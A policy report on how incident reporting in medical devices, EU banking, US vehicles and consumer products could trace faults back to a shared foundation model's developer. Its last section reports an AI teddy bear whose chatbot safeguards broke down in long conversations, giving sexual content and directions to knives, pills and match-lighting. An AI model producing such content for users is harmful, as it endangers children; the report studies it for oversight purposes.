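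Repeat testing could also help after an accident. If the maker suspected the model, it could run the child's case through the old and new versions many times while keeping the rest of the assistant the same. If only the new version tripled the dose, the update would be the likely cause, and the developer's engineers would have a fault they could reproduce. The maker can do this only if the developer has kept the old version and the maker has recorded which version it was using at the time of the accident.

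All of these measures concern information the maker needs from the developer. Hall Render already advises companies to review their contracts for AI models, checking version control, update notices, audit rights and incident response. Many of them need to negotiate these terms anyway, so they could add a clause requiring the maker to tell the developer about serious failures. But the developer would then depend on each customer to keep its promise, and no regulator would check that it did.

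### A confidential file on the model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model often doesn't know how the developer trained the model or where it tends to fail, and the developer may not want to tell each customer. The FDA therefore asks whether developers should be able to submit a Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer would send the file to the FDA in confidence and could allow companies to refer to it in their applications. FDA reviewers could then read the information without those companies seeing it.

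The FDA already accepts master files for other devices and has a similar arrangement for drugs. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc gives the example of a gel capsule maker. It may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA has to know them when it assesses a drug.

Hall Render and Innolitics describe what the FDA would like to see in the file:

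- the model's architecture and where its training data came from;
- the uses the developer supports, known limitations and the ways the model fails, particularly in healthcare;
- results on health-related tests, including results for different groups of patients;
- the model's safety guardrails;
- any commitment to announce updates;
- whether audit logs (records of what the model received and produced) are available.

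The last two items would be useful after an injury, because investigators need to know whether the model had changed and whether anyone still has the original exchange. The section on failures could improve if the developer added what it learned from accidents. But the proposal only covers information that the developer sends to the FDA. The FDA would not have to tell the developer when a product built on its model hurt someone, so the developer might keep filing updated descriptions of the model's weaknesses without hearing about the worst of them.

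Submitting a file would not authorise a model for medical use, and the product maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective. This may reassure developers that do not want to become device companies. But they have little reason to submit a file, since preparing one takes work and mainly benefits their customers. In Question 25, the FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks openness could become a selling point, because device companies would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. That seems plausible for developers that want healthcare business, but medical devices may be too small a market to matter much to a large developer.

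### Using the file to connect reports

With some additions, the file could also serve as an index of injuries by model. Most of the links would exist already:

1. The developer submits a file on its model, and the FDA gives the file a number.
2. The product maker cites that number when it applies to sell the clinical assistant.
3. The FDA clears the assistant and gives the clearance a number too.
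4. After an injury, the maker fills in the incident form, which has a field for the clearance number.

FDA staff could start with the report on the overdose, look up the assistant's clearance and find the file on the model. They could then list every other product that cites the same file and search MAUDE for similar errors. If two more products had also confused daily amounts with single doses, the FDA would have a signal that it could not have obtained from product names. This would require no new field on the form and no extra work from hospitals.

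The biggest weakness of such an index is that it would show only the model a maker cited when it applied. By the date of the injury, the maker might have switched to a newer version or another developer's model. If it documented the switch in its own quality records, it might not have told the FDA. The index would also miss every product whose developer had not submitted a file, or whose maker had downloaded a model with public weights without asking permission. Some products use several models, and the report may not show which of them produced the faulty output.

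The FDA could fix much of this by asking the maker to put the file number and the model version, as of the day of the event, on the incident report. The maker can check its own records for these, which a nurse cannot do. Part 803 already lets the FDA ask a maker for more information about a particular report, so the agency could start with the serious cases and ask which model was involved whenever a report describes wrong advice or a wrong calculation.

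With an index, the FDA could identify which model to look at, but it would still have to contact the developer. It could do this without revealing much, since the main facts of the report are in MAUDE and the developer already knows which makers have its permission to cite the file. The developer could also start without the FDA, by keeping a list of those makers' products and searching MAUDE for them every week. This would take little work, and it would not depend on reports naming the model. But the public narratives are short, so the developer would probably have to ask the product maker for the inputs and outputs before it could investigate.

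Other authorities and outside researchers could not use confidential files to connect reports to models, so a public record might suit them better. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* includes an example of a model card (a short description of an AI system) inside the summary that the agency publishes when it clears a device. If makers named the foundation model on that card and kept the card current, anyone could connect a MAUDE report to a model. Makers may object that this would reveal their supplier to competitors.

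### What doctors, device companies and developers want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked for technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best able to evaluate them. This is a good argument, because a doctor who sees a few dozen drafts a day cannot measure how often the assistant is wrong, but the groups' members also have an obvious interest in avoiding liability.

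Incident reports already go to the right place if the product maker alone is responsible. If the model developer must share the responsibility, someone will have to tell it when its model fails.

Business groups put more weight on flexibility. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, healthcare systems and foundation model providers, responded to the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the FDA to work with industry and standards bodies to develop tests of how well a product performs defined tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising an emergency. It also wants the FDA to drop the broader term "competency", which it thinks could suggest that a system has human-like ability. Shared task definitions could also help with incident reports. If every maker described dose calculation the same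 way, investigators could compare failures at that task across products.

The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries between risk categories, because companies might design products to stay just below one. Reporting rules can have the same effect. If only products that cite a master file had to name their model on incident reports, some makers would have a reason not to cite one. The duty would work better if it applied to every device built on a foundation model.

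The disagreement over how much needs to change predates the discussion paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers before and after a product goes on sale were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). On incident reports, AdvaMed has a point about legal powers, because the FDA can already demand reports and ask makers follow-up questions. But the agency has no routine for asking about the model and passing the answer on.

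### Device reports in Britain

In Great Britain, device makers report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Since June 2025 they have had 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly worsened, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Patients and health workers can report directly to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, so a British doctor who noticed the wrong dose could alert the regulator without waiting for the product maker. But the doctor would usually know only the assistant's name, and the MHRA would have to ask the maker which model it uses.

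Britain has also been reconsidering how it regulates medical AI. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, makes recommendations for a future framework and includes chapters on regulation throughout a product's life and on "system-wide responsibility and safe management". The commission's chairs write that people want accountability to remain clear and want someone to hear their concerns and act on them. For a product built on another company's model, that would mean passing a patient's complaint on to the model developer whenever only the developer can correct the fault.

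## Banking: incident reports and the register of technology suppliers

Financial supervisors in the EU already have part of an index of which products share a model, whereas a device regulator would have to build one. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which replaces most of the AI Act's incident reporting for banks, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to name the supplier when they report a major computer failure that began with one. If one bank's assistant proved faulty, a supervisor might use these two records to find other banks that use the same developer's models. But the rules are much better suited to service outages than to models that give wrong answers.

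### What a bank reports

Financial firms must report major information and communication technology (ICT) incidents to their supervisory authority, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 3 Article 19*. They must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, according to Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and a final one with the root cause about a month later.

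The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) sets out the single template that all firms use. If the incident began at a supplier, the first notice must include that supplier's name and identification code.

The supervisor passes the details to other financial authorities and to cybersecurity bodies, and it may send feedback to the firm. These provisions, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, do not require anyone to send the report to the supplier or to the AI Office.

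### The register

Article 28 of DORA requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services. Each entry gives the supplier's name and code, the type of service and the business function it supports. A function is "critical or important" if, roughly, its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. For these functions, the register also covers the supply chain, starting with the direct supplier and continuing to any subcontractors whose failure would impair the service.

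The incident reports and the register are designed to be linked. In the preamble to its template, the European Commission says that firms should identify companies in both records with the same kinds of code. A supervisor can therefore take a supplier's code from an incident report and search other banks' registers for it.

The register lists companies and services but has no field for a model's name or version. The standard service types include data analysis and several kinds of cloud service, but not AI models. Supervisors also collect the registers only about once a year, so a bank could change models twice between collections.

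### Who counts as a critical supplier

The EU has three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. Together they directly oversee the suppliers on which the financial sector most depends, and they have already used the registers to choose those suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process. The authorities collected the registers, then assessed how important each supplier was and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that met the criteria could object before the final decision.

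The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts them into cloud, data centre and network providers, and sellers of specialised financial technology. No company was listed simply for developing foundation models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. When a bank buys an OpenAI or Anthropic model through a listed cloud company, the authorities can oversee the model only as part of the cloud company's service.

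Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. There is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gives a similar account.

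Designation would give a financial supervisor direct access to the developer. The lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. It could use these powers to ask why a model misreads account data. But its job is to check that critical suppliers manage their own risks well enough to keep their services resilient, and DORA would not require it to show the developer what banks had reported about the model.

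When deciding which suppliers to designate, the authorities start from the registers, although DORA also counts firms' indirect reliance on a supplier through subcontractors. If most banks enter only the cloud company, the developer will look less important than it is, and the authorities will have a weaker case for designating it.

### A wrong balance

Suppose a bank with two million customers builds an assistant for its own app, making it both the product maker and the deployer. It buys access to a foundation model through a cloud company and has no contract with the model's developer.

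After an update to the model, the assistant starts counting overdraft limits as customers' own money. A customer with €200 in her account and a €500 overdraft limit asks how much she has, and the assistant answers €700. The fault lasts three days, though the bank's ledger is correct throughout. Of the 300,000 people who use the assistant, 40,000 get an inflated figure, and some of them overspend and pay interest.

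The bank must first decide whether this is an ICT-related incident. DORA's definition, quoted in ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), requires that the event compromise "the security of the network and information systems" and harm the firm's data or services. DORA takes its meaning of "security" from EU cybersecurity law, where the word also covers the integrity of data that a system processes. The wrong balance in the assistant's answer was processed data, so the event could meet the security condition even though nobody broke in and every system kept running.

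The bank could reply that its data was sound and that the assistant explained it badly, as a poorly trained clerk might. The broader reading seems better here, because customers were using the assistant to look up their accounts. But the bank is the first to decide which reading applies, and it won't file a report if it prefers the narrow one.

If it is an incident, the bank must then work out whether it is major. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, it normally has to affect a critical service and meet at least two of six further thresholds. Providing bank accounts requires a licence, so the first condition is probably met. Four of the thresholds could matter:

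- Duration: the limit is 24 hours, and the fault lasted three days. The count starts when the fault began, even if nobody noticed until later.
- Customers: the limit is 10% of those who use the affected service, or 100,000 people. The 40,000 are 13% of the assistant's users but only 2% of the bank's customers, so the result depends on what the bank calls "the service".
- Reputation: repeated complaints from different customers are enough.
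- Cost: the limit is €100,000, which refunds and staff time might exceed.

The incident is probably major because the errors lasted three days and led to a stream of complaints, though it probably would not be if the bank had fixed the fault within an afternoon.

The report would tell the supervisor a good deal about the bank and rather less about the model.

| Part of the template | What the bank would probably enter |
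|---|---|
| Origin of the incident | The cloud company's name and code |
| Affected areas | Customer service; account information |
| Affected components | The assistant, perhaps with the model's name and version |
| Root cause | "Third-party failures", or "other" under system failure |
| Other authorities informed | "None" |

The entry on components is the most likely place to find the model. The European Commission requires a description or name of the affected software, with version information and the outside supplier's name "where available". A careful bank could record exactly which model it was using, but others could write only "customer chatbot". Whether a bank knows the model's version is a separate technical problem.

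The root-cause categories are less helpful. One covers poor software performance, but its examples are slow responses and excessive use of computing resources. No category covers software that runs normally but gives a wrong answer. Two banks with the same fault might report it differently, one under "third-party failures" and the other under "insufficient software testing", and a supervisor who sorted reports by cause would separate them.

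### From one bank to the others

The supervisor now wants to know which other banks have the same problem. If it searches the registers for the cloud company's code, it will find a huge number of firms, most of which buy storage or computing power. Filtering by type of service would shorten the list but would not show which firms use the model.

A search for the developer works better if the report names it. The results would include every bank with a direct contract and every bank that listed the developer as a subcontractor. They would leave out banks that do not consider their assistant critical, because those banks don't have to record its supply chain. Some cloud companies run a developer's model on their own servers under a licence, and a bank using such a service may not think of the developer as a subcontractor.

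So the supervisor cannot match the report against the register to list the banks that use this version of the model. But it may not need that list, because if the search produced 60 banks, it could write to all of them, describe the overdraft error and ask whether their assistants make it. That would take a few days. DORA doesn't require this, but the supervisor's existing powers to request information should be enough.

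The developer might hear of the fault through the cloud company. DORA requires contracts for ICT services to oblige the supplier to help with incidents involving its service, so the bank has a good reason to send the cloud company examples of the wrong balances. Whether the cloud company forwards them depends on its agreement with the developer.

### Why outages are easier to report

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026). The great majority were major mainly because of how long they lasted or how many customers and transactions they affected, according to an extract in nocash.ro's *ESAs publish first Report on major ICT incidents under DORA* (2026). About 16% met the threshold for reputational impact. Firms classed 51% as system failures, although the authorities warn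 that reporting habits may have influenced that figure.

The authorities also recognised shared causes. They traced a peak in February to a failure of TARGET2, a payment system run by central banks, and one in April to the blackout in Spain and Portugal. They explain that many small banks in the same group often rely on the same infrastructure, so one failure can produce dozens of reports. Pooling these reports reveals the shared cause because the banks all fail on the same day. The overdraft error would probably not create a peak, because banks might notice it at different times, in some cases only after a customer had complained repeatedly.

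Under DORA, several minor incidents at one firm can together count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause. The rule does not combine incidents across firms. If the same model gave wrong information to 4,000 customers at each of ten banks, each bank might stay below the thresholds, although 40,000 people were affected.

The template does allow a supplier that caused an incident and files reports on its customers' behalf to combine them into one, but only if each firm has classified the incident as major, all the firms are in one country and answer to the same authority, and that authority has agreed. The largest banks have to report individually. A cloud company could use this option for an outage, but it would be of little use for a fault that most of the banks had not yet discovered.

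Biased outputs are even harder to catch. A loan-scoring system that discriminates stays online, and its data may be accurate. Applicants see only their own result, so they have little reason to complain. The bias would also be hard to classify as a breach of security, even in the broad sense. A bank could therefore comply fully with DORA without ever reporting it.

### Notices that travel from supplier to bank

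Britain has a separate regime for critical suppliers. Since 1 January 2025, three financial regulators have been able to directly oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. The first four designations, effective from July 2026, covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added five more suppliers in November. None of the nine is a specialist model developer, and the Treasury expects the number of designated suppliers to stay small.

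Unlike DORA, the British rules require critical suppliers to report serious incidents themselves, both to the regulators and to the firms they serve. But the oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system. Wraight notes that the Treasury gives certain technology platforms as an example. A cloud company's model service might not be covered, even if the company is on the list. In January 2026 the British regulators and the three EU authorities agreed to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, so a problem that one side found could reach the other.

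American rules also rely on notices from suppliers. Since 2022, three federal banking regulators have required companies that provide certain services to banks to notify each affected bank as soon as possible when a serious computer incident has disrupted those services, or is likely to disrupt them, for four hours or more. Once a bank determines that an incident is serious enough to report, it has 36 hours to tell its regulator.

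These notices travel away from the developer, which makes sense for an outage because the supplier usually knows first that its servers are down. When a model gives wrong answers, the bank often knows first, because it has the complaints and transcripts while the developer's systems show a model that is responding normally. Neither the British nor the American rule requires the bank to tell the developer what it has found. A developer that sells through a cloud company may not have to notify the bank either, since the bank is not its customer.

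### Dependence on the same few models

Financial supervisors have worried about many firms relying on the same AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. That October the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a vulnerability and urged authorities to monitor it better.

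The concern has grown as banks have adopted AI. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks now use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In a speech on 30 September 2026, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. The ECB raised the issue of shared suppliers again in November. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier.

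These are good reasons to map dependence on models, but they are not evidence that a shared model has already caused the same error at several banks. The adoption figure does not show how many banks use any one model, and the ECB's figure covers cyber incidents at all kinds of supplier. Much official attention has also gone to AI as a tool for attackers. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that the three EU authorities issued a joint statement in August 2026 about the cyber risks of advanced models, but better defences against hackers would not address the overdraft error.

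A bank that operates in several countries may have to describe one incident on several different forms. In April 2025 the FSB published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of data fields for operational incidents, including cyberattacks, that could help with comparing reports. National authorities can adopt all of it, part of it or none. The FSB had outages and attacks in mind, so supervisors would not learn from FIRE alone which model a bank's assistant relied on. But if the FSB added a field for the model identifier, supervisors in different countries could search for the same model without first agreeing on a form.

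## Road vehicles: crash reports, recalls and shared components

An American carmaker that reports a fault in something it bought must name the supplier, as a European bank must. Vehicle law goes further by also requiring a supplier that reports a defective part to name every manufacturer that bought it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can therefore trace a fault from one brand of car to the supplier and on to other brands. But both duties start only once a company or NHTSA has decided there is a safety defect. Earlier crash reports may not mention the supplier.

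### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes that involve automation. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions (as in a robotaxi), and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

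A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For automated driving, it must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away, and it must report many less serious crashes by the middle of the following month.

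NHTSA expects about 3,700 new reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on automated driving (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Its staff use the reports as an early warning to pick out crashes that deserve investigation, then ask the company for more information. By 2023 the reports had led NHTSA to encourage several voluntary recalls of automated driving equipment, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

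The order applies to suppliers as well as carmakers. NHTSA counts driving software as vehicle equipment, and its 2025 list of companies includes Nvidia, Mobileye, Qualcomm and Wayve, which sell driving systems or the chips and software for them. Under earlier versions of the order, each supplier was supposed to file its own report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained in its *Auto Innovators Comment to PRA Notice on SGO* (2021) that one crash could produce four reports, from the carmaker and the suppliers of the car's camera, radar and processors.

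These duplicates could have helped trace a shared fault, because they showed whose technology was in the car. But NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that they added little to investigations and sometimes caused confusion when it wasn't clear that two reports described the same crash. Since June 2025, one report per crash has been enough, unless another company has materially different information. A supplier must still make sure that someone has reported any crash it knows about, but if the carmaker has, NHTSA may receive nothing from the supplier.

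The order also seems to require less detail about software than before. The form in use from 2023, described in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, had separate fields for the versions of the whole system, its hardware and its software, and a field for other companies that ought to report the same crash. The 2025 order refers to a single "automation feature version", which can be a trade name or other designator. A carmaker could presumably enter the name it uses in its advertising and a release number, which would identify the product but not necessarily the model inside it.

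Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and crash description confidential. NHTSA's investigators can still read them, but a model developer using the public data cannot.

Carmakers never learn of some crashes. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it. The product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post and of the other a month later from federal investigators. It was collecting data from its cars at the time but had not set up the collection to find crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies look for crashes in any data they can receive. A supplier with no data connection to the cars will usually know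 even less than the carmaker.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. It noted that one common form of steering assistance was available in about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year. Carmakers have to review every crash they hear of to find the reportable ones, and the number to review will grow. The Alliance thinks NHTSA could rely on drivers' complaints and on the claims data that manufacturers already submit every quarter. But the quarterly data do not show which cars have automation, so they would be a poor substitute, and NHTSA decided to keep the Level 2 reports.

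NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It could add fields for the driving model's developer and version when it does, although in 2026 it rejected most requests for extra data because of the burden on companies.

### Defect reports

The rules for recalls are in Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations, reproduced in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015). A manufacturer must file a report within five working days after it or NHTSA determines that a defect affects safety. The report must describe the defect, identify the recalled vehicles and explain how they differ from similar ones left out of the recall. It must also include a chronology of the complaints, warranty claims and other events that led to the determination.

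For cars, Part 573 requires the make, model, year and dates of manufacture, plus anything else "necessary to describe the vehicles". It does not specifically require a software version, but if only cars with a certain software release have the fault, the manufacturer should normally have to give the version as part of that description.

If another company made the defective component, Part 573 requires the carmaker to give that company's name, address and telephone number. If the carmaker does not know who made the component, it must name whoever supplied it. When the supplier files its own report, it must give the same contact details for every manufacturer that bought the component for new vehicles or equipment.

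If only one carmaker uses the component, a report from either the carmaker or the supplier is enough. If several use it, the supplier must report on the component and each carmaker must report on its own vehicles.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and noncompliance responsibility*, the carmaker is responsible for defects in the parts it fits before sale. Naming the supplier does not change this.

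### Takata

The largest recall in American history began with airbag inflators made by one supplier, the Japanese company Takata. An inflator is a metal canister in which a propellant burns to fill the airbag with gas. Takata's propellant contained ammonium nitrate, which can deteriorate over years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast. When that happens, the canister bursts and throws metal fragments at the driver or passenger.

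An inflator ruptured in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, and Honda and Takata treated it as an isolated case. After more ruptures, Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008 and several hundred thousand more in 2009. NHTSA looked into the timing of those recalls and closed its inquiry in 2010. Everyone involved knew that Takata had made the inflators, but the companies blamed production mistakes in particular batches, so NHTSA had little reason to examine other brands.

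In April 2013 Takata filed a defect report on some of its passenger-side inflators, and Honda, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and BMW recalled more than three million vehicles worldwide. Takata still attributed the problem to how it had made certain batches. NHTSA opened a broader investigation in June 2014, after ruptures in Florida and Puerto Rico in cars from several manufacturers. The cars shared a supplier and a hot, humid climate, which suggested that the propellant was deteriorating with age and that far more inflators could be dangerous.

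NHTSA then issued special orders that required Takata to answer questions under oath, and in November 2014 it demanded that the company recall driver-side inflators nationwide. Takata refused, arguing that NHTSA could order recalls by makers of vehicles and replacement parts, but not by a supplier of original parts. In February 2015 NHTSA began fining Takata $14,000 a day for failing to cooperate fully with the investigation.

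Takata relented in May 2015 and declared the inflators defective nationwide, which required carmakers to recall the vehicles. That November it accepted a $70 million penalty, with up to $130 million more if it broke the agreement, and promised to phase out the propellant. An independent monitor checked its compliance. NHTSA also took charge of the carmakers' repair schedules so that the most dangerous cars would get scarce replacement parts first. The recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 carmakers. The defective inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States.

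The nationwide recall came 11 years after the Alabama rupture. Takata had given carmakers false test data, for which it pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017, and most carmakers other than Honda had few ruptures of their own to study. The delay was not caused by a missing supplier's name. A model identifier on every AI incident report would help a regulator find related cases sooner, but someone would still have to suspect the shared component and question the developer's explanation.

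Takata argued that only the carmaker can be made to recall original equipment. The developer of a driving model could argue the same, because a model that a carmaker installs before sale is also original equipment. No court settled the point, because Takata signed an agreement. NHTSA can still demand information from a developer, as it did from Takata.

### Waymo and the carmakers that buy their models

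Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, trains its own driving model and can monitor its own fleet, so the engineers who can change the model work for the company that receives the crash data. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo finished updating its fleet in January 2024 and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February. It has issued more recalls since, including in 2026.

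If the two cars had come from different manufacturers that had bought the same model, each manufacturer would have seen only one strange accident. This is becoming more likely. Nissan plans to use a driving model from the British company Wayve in its driver assistance from 2027, and Mercedes-Benz uses driving software from Nvidia. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a driving model with public weights. Other companies can retrain it or use it to train a smaller model that runs in the car.

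Carmakers often add AI models to their voice assistants through another company. In 2024 Volkswagen began adding OpenAI's ChatGPT to its cars through the software company Cerence, while Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, used SoundHound. NHTSA's crash-reporting order was not written for such assistants. If one told a driver that a brake warning could wait until next week, and the brakes failed the next day and caused a crash, the crash would be reportable under the order only if a driving system was also on.

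### Where a recall would find the shared model

Suppose that three carmakers buy the same driving model and that an update causes it to mistake some closed lanes for open ones. Each carmaker has two serious crashes. (In Europe, the AI Act's incident reporting does not cover vehicles, but a UN regulation quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation requires makers of driver assistance systems to notify the vehicle approval authority of safety-critical events.)

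NHTSA would receive six crash reports under three brands, probably with three different names for the driving feature. The reports could look unrelated unless an investigator noticed that all six crashes involved closed lanes or already knew that the carmakers had the same supplier.

The connection would become much easier to find once one carmaker decided that the model was defective. That carmaker would have to give NHTSA the developer's name, and NHTSA could ask the developer which other companies use the model. If the developer filed its own defect report, it would have to list those companies without being asked. The other carmakers using the model would then have to examine their cars. NHTSA gets a list of buyers only after somebody has found a defect, whereas a financial supervisor in the EU has its register of suppliers before anything goes wrong.

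However, the first carmaker might never name the developer. It could fix its cars by adding a rule that keeps them out of any lane marked as closed on a digital map. It might describe the defect as a missing safeguard in its own software, which would be at least partly true. NHTSA would have no supplier to contact, and the other two carmakers' cars would still have the fault.

A downloaded model would be harder to trace. A carmaker that had retrained Alpamayo on its own data could reasonably consider itself the manufacturer of the result. Nvidia would have to list companies that "purchase" a defective component, but a company that downloads a free model has arguably purchased nothing, and Nvidia might not know about the download. The fault could also predate Alpamayo, which Nvidia built on another of its models, Cosmos Reason. Nvidia trained the first version of Cosmos Reason from Qwen, an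 open model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Reports about the same voice-assistant model could name different suppliers. If Volkswagen and Stellantis both found a dangerous fault in ChatGPT's answers, one might name Cerence and the other SoundHound. NHTSA would have to ask both suppliers before it found OpenAI. It is also unclear how far the recall rules cover a model that runs on a developer's servers and only gives advice. In its crash-reporting order, NHTSA defines equipment as driving systems installed on a vehicle or used to control or operate it. This definition suits driving models but is a poor fit for voice assistants.

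Even a successful recall would reach only the car industry. If the same foundation model gave bad advice in a car and in a clinical assistant, Part 573 would not require NHTSA to tell the FDA or a frontier AI authority.

### Proving that a model is defective

A ruptured airbag inflator leaves unusual evidence, such as metal fragments in victims, but a driving model's mistake may look like an ordinary accident. In a Level 2 car, the carmaker can also blame the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road. NHTSA does not have to accept that explanation, and it also considers whether companies have designed their systems for foreseeable misuse, such as drivers paying too little attention.

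Investigators could cut open and test old Takata airbag inflators, but they needed large numbers because the inflators had aged differently and most would never have ruptured. Copies of the same version of an AI model do not age, so a fault that engineers can reproduce in one copy is present in all of them. Whether the fault causes a crash still depends on each car's cameras, computer and other software. To reproduce the fault, engineers need the recorded sensor data and the exact version of the model that was driving the car.

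Nobody would have to explain why the model made the mistake. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. NHTSA pressed for the nationwide Takata recall before researchers had fully explained the ruptures. This approach also suits neural networks, whose errors even their developers often cannot explain.

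Deciding how many failures are significant is harder. Every driving system will sometimes crash, and NHTSA's crash reports do not include how many miles each company's cars have driven. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates, but for a shared model it would need the figures from every carmaker that uses the model.

A software repair is also harder to verify than a mechanical one. Replacing an airbag inflator removes the dangerous part, but a model updated overnight in thousands of cars may still make the same mistake in situations that nobody tested. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported new violations even after Waymo began updating the cars.

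## Consumer products: an AI toy, public complaints and the model developer

In November 2025 a consumer group reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had discussed sex with testers and told them where to find knives. About a day later OpenAI, whose model the bear used, cut off the toy maker's access. No regulator seems to have been involved in that decision. The United States has two official systems that could have received a complaint about the bear, but neither routinely passes complaints to the developer of a model inside another company's product.

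### What the testers found

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a nonprofit that investigates consumer products, has published 40 reports on toy safety. For the latest, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One could not hold an internet connection, which left Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, and two rivals, Miko 3 and Curio's Grok (unrelated to the AI model Grok).

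The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, such as guns, matches and pills. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. The toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so the results are only a sample of what the toys might say.

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose another model on a website. With GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that they should ask an adult. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, it usually gave a little information and changed the subject. In long exchanges, its safeguards failed and it described sexual practices in detail, including some the researchers had not mentioned. Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but only after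 the researchers switched it to a model from the French developer Mistral.

Later accounts mixed up the two models. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes the match-lighting instructions to GPT-4o. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* makes the opposite mistake, attributing the directions to knives and pills to Mistral's model. An engineer who relied on either account would have looked for one of the faults in the wrong model. The OECD entry also describes the bear as giving these instructions to children, but the people talking to it were adult researchers.

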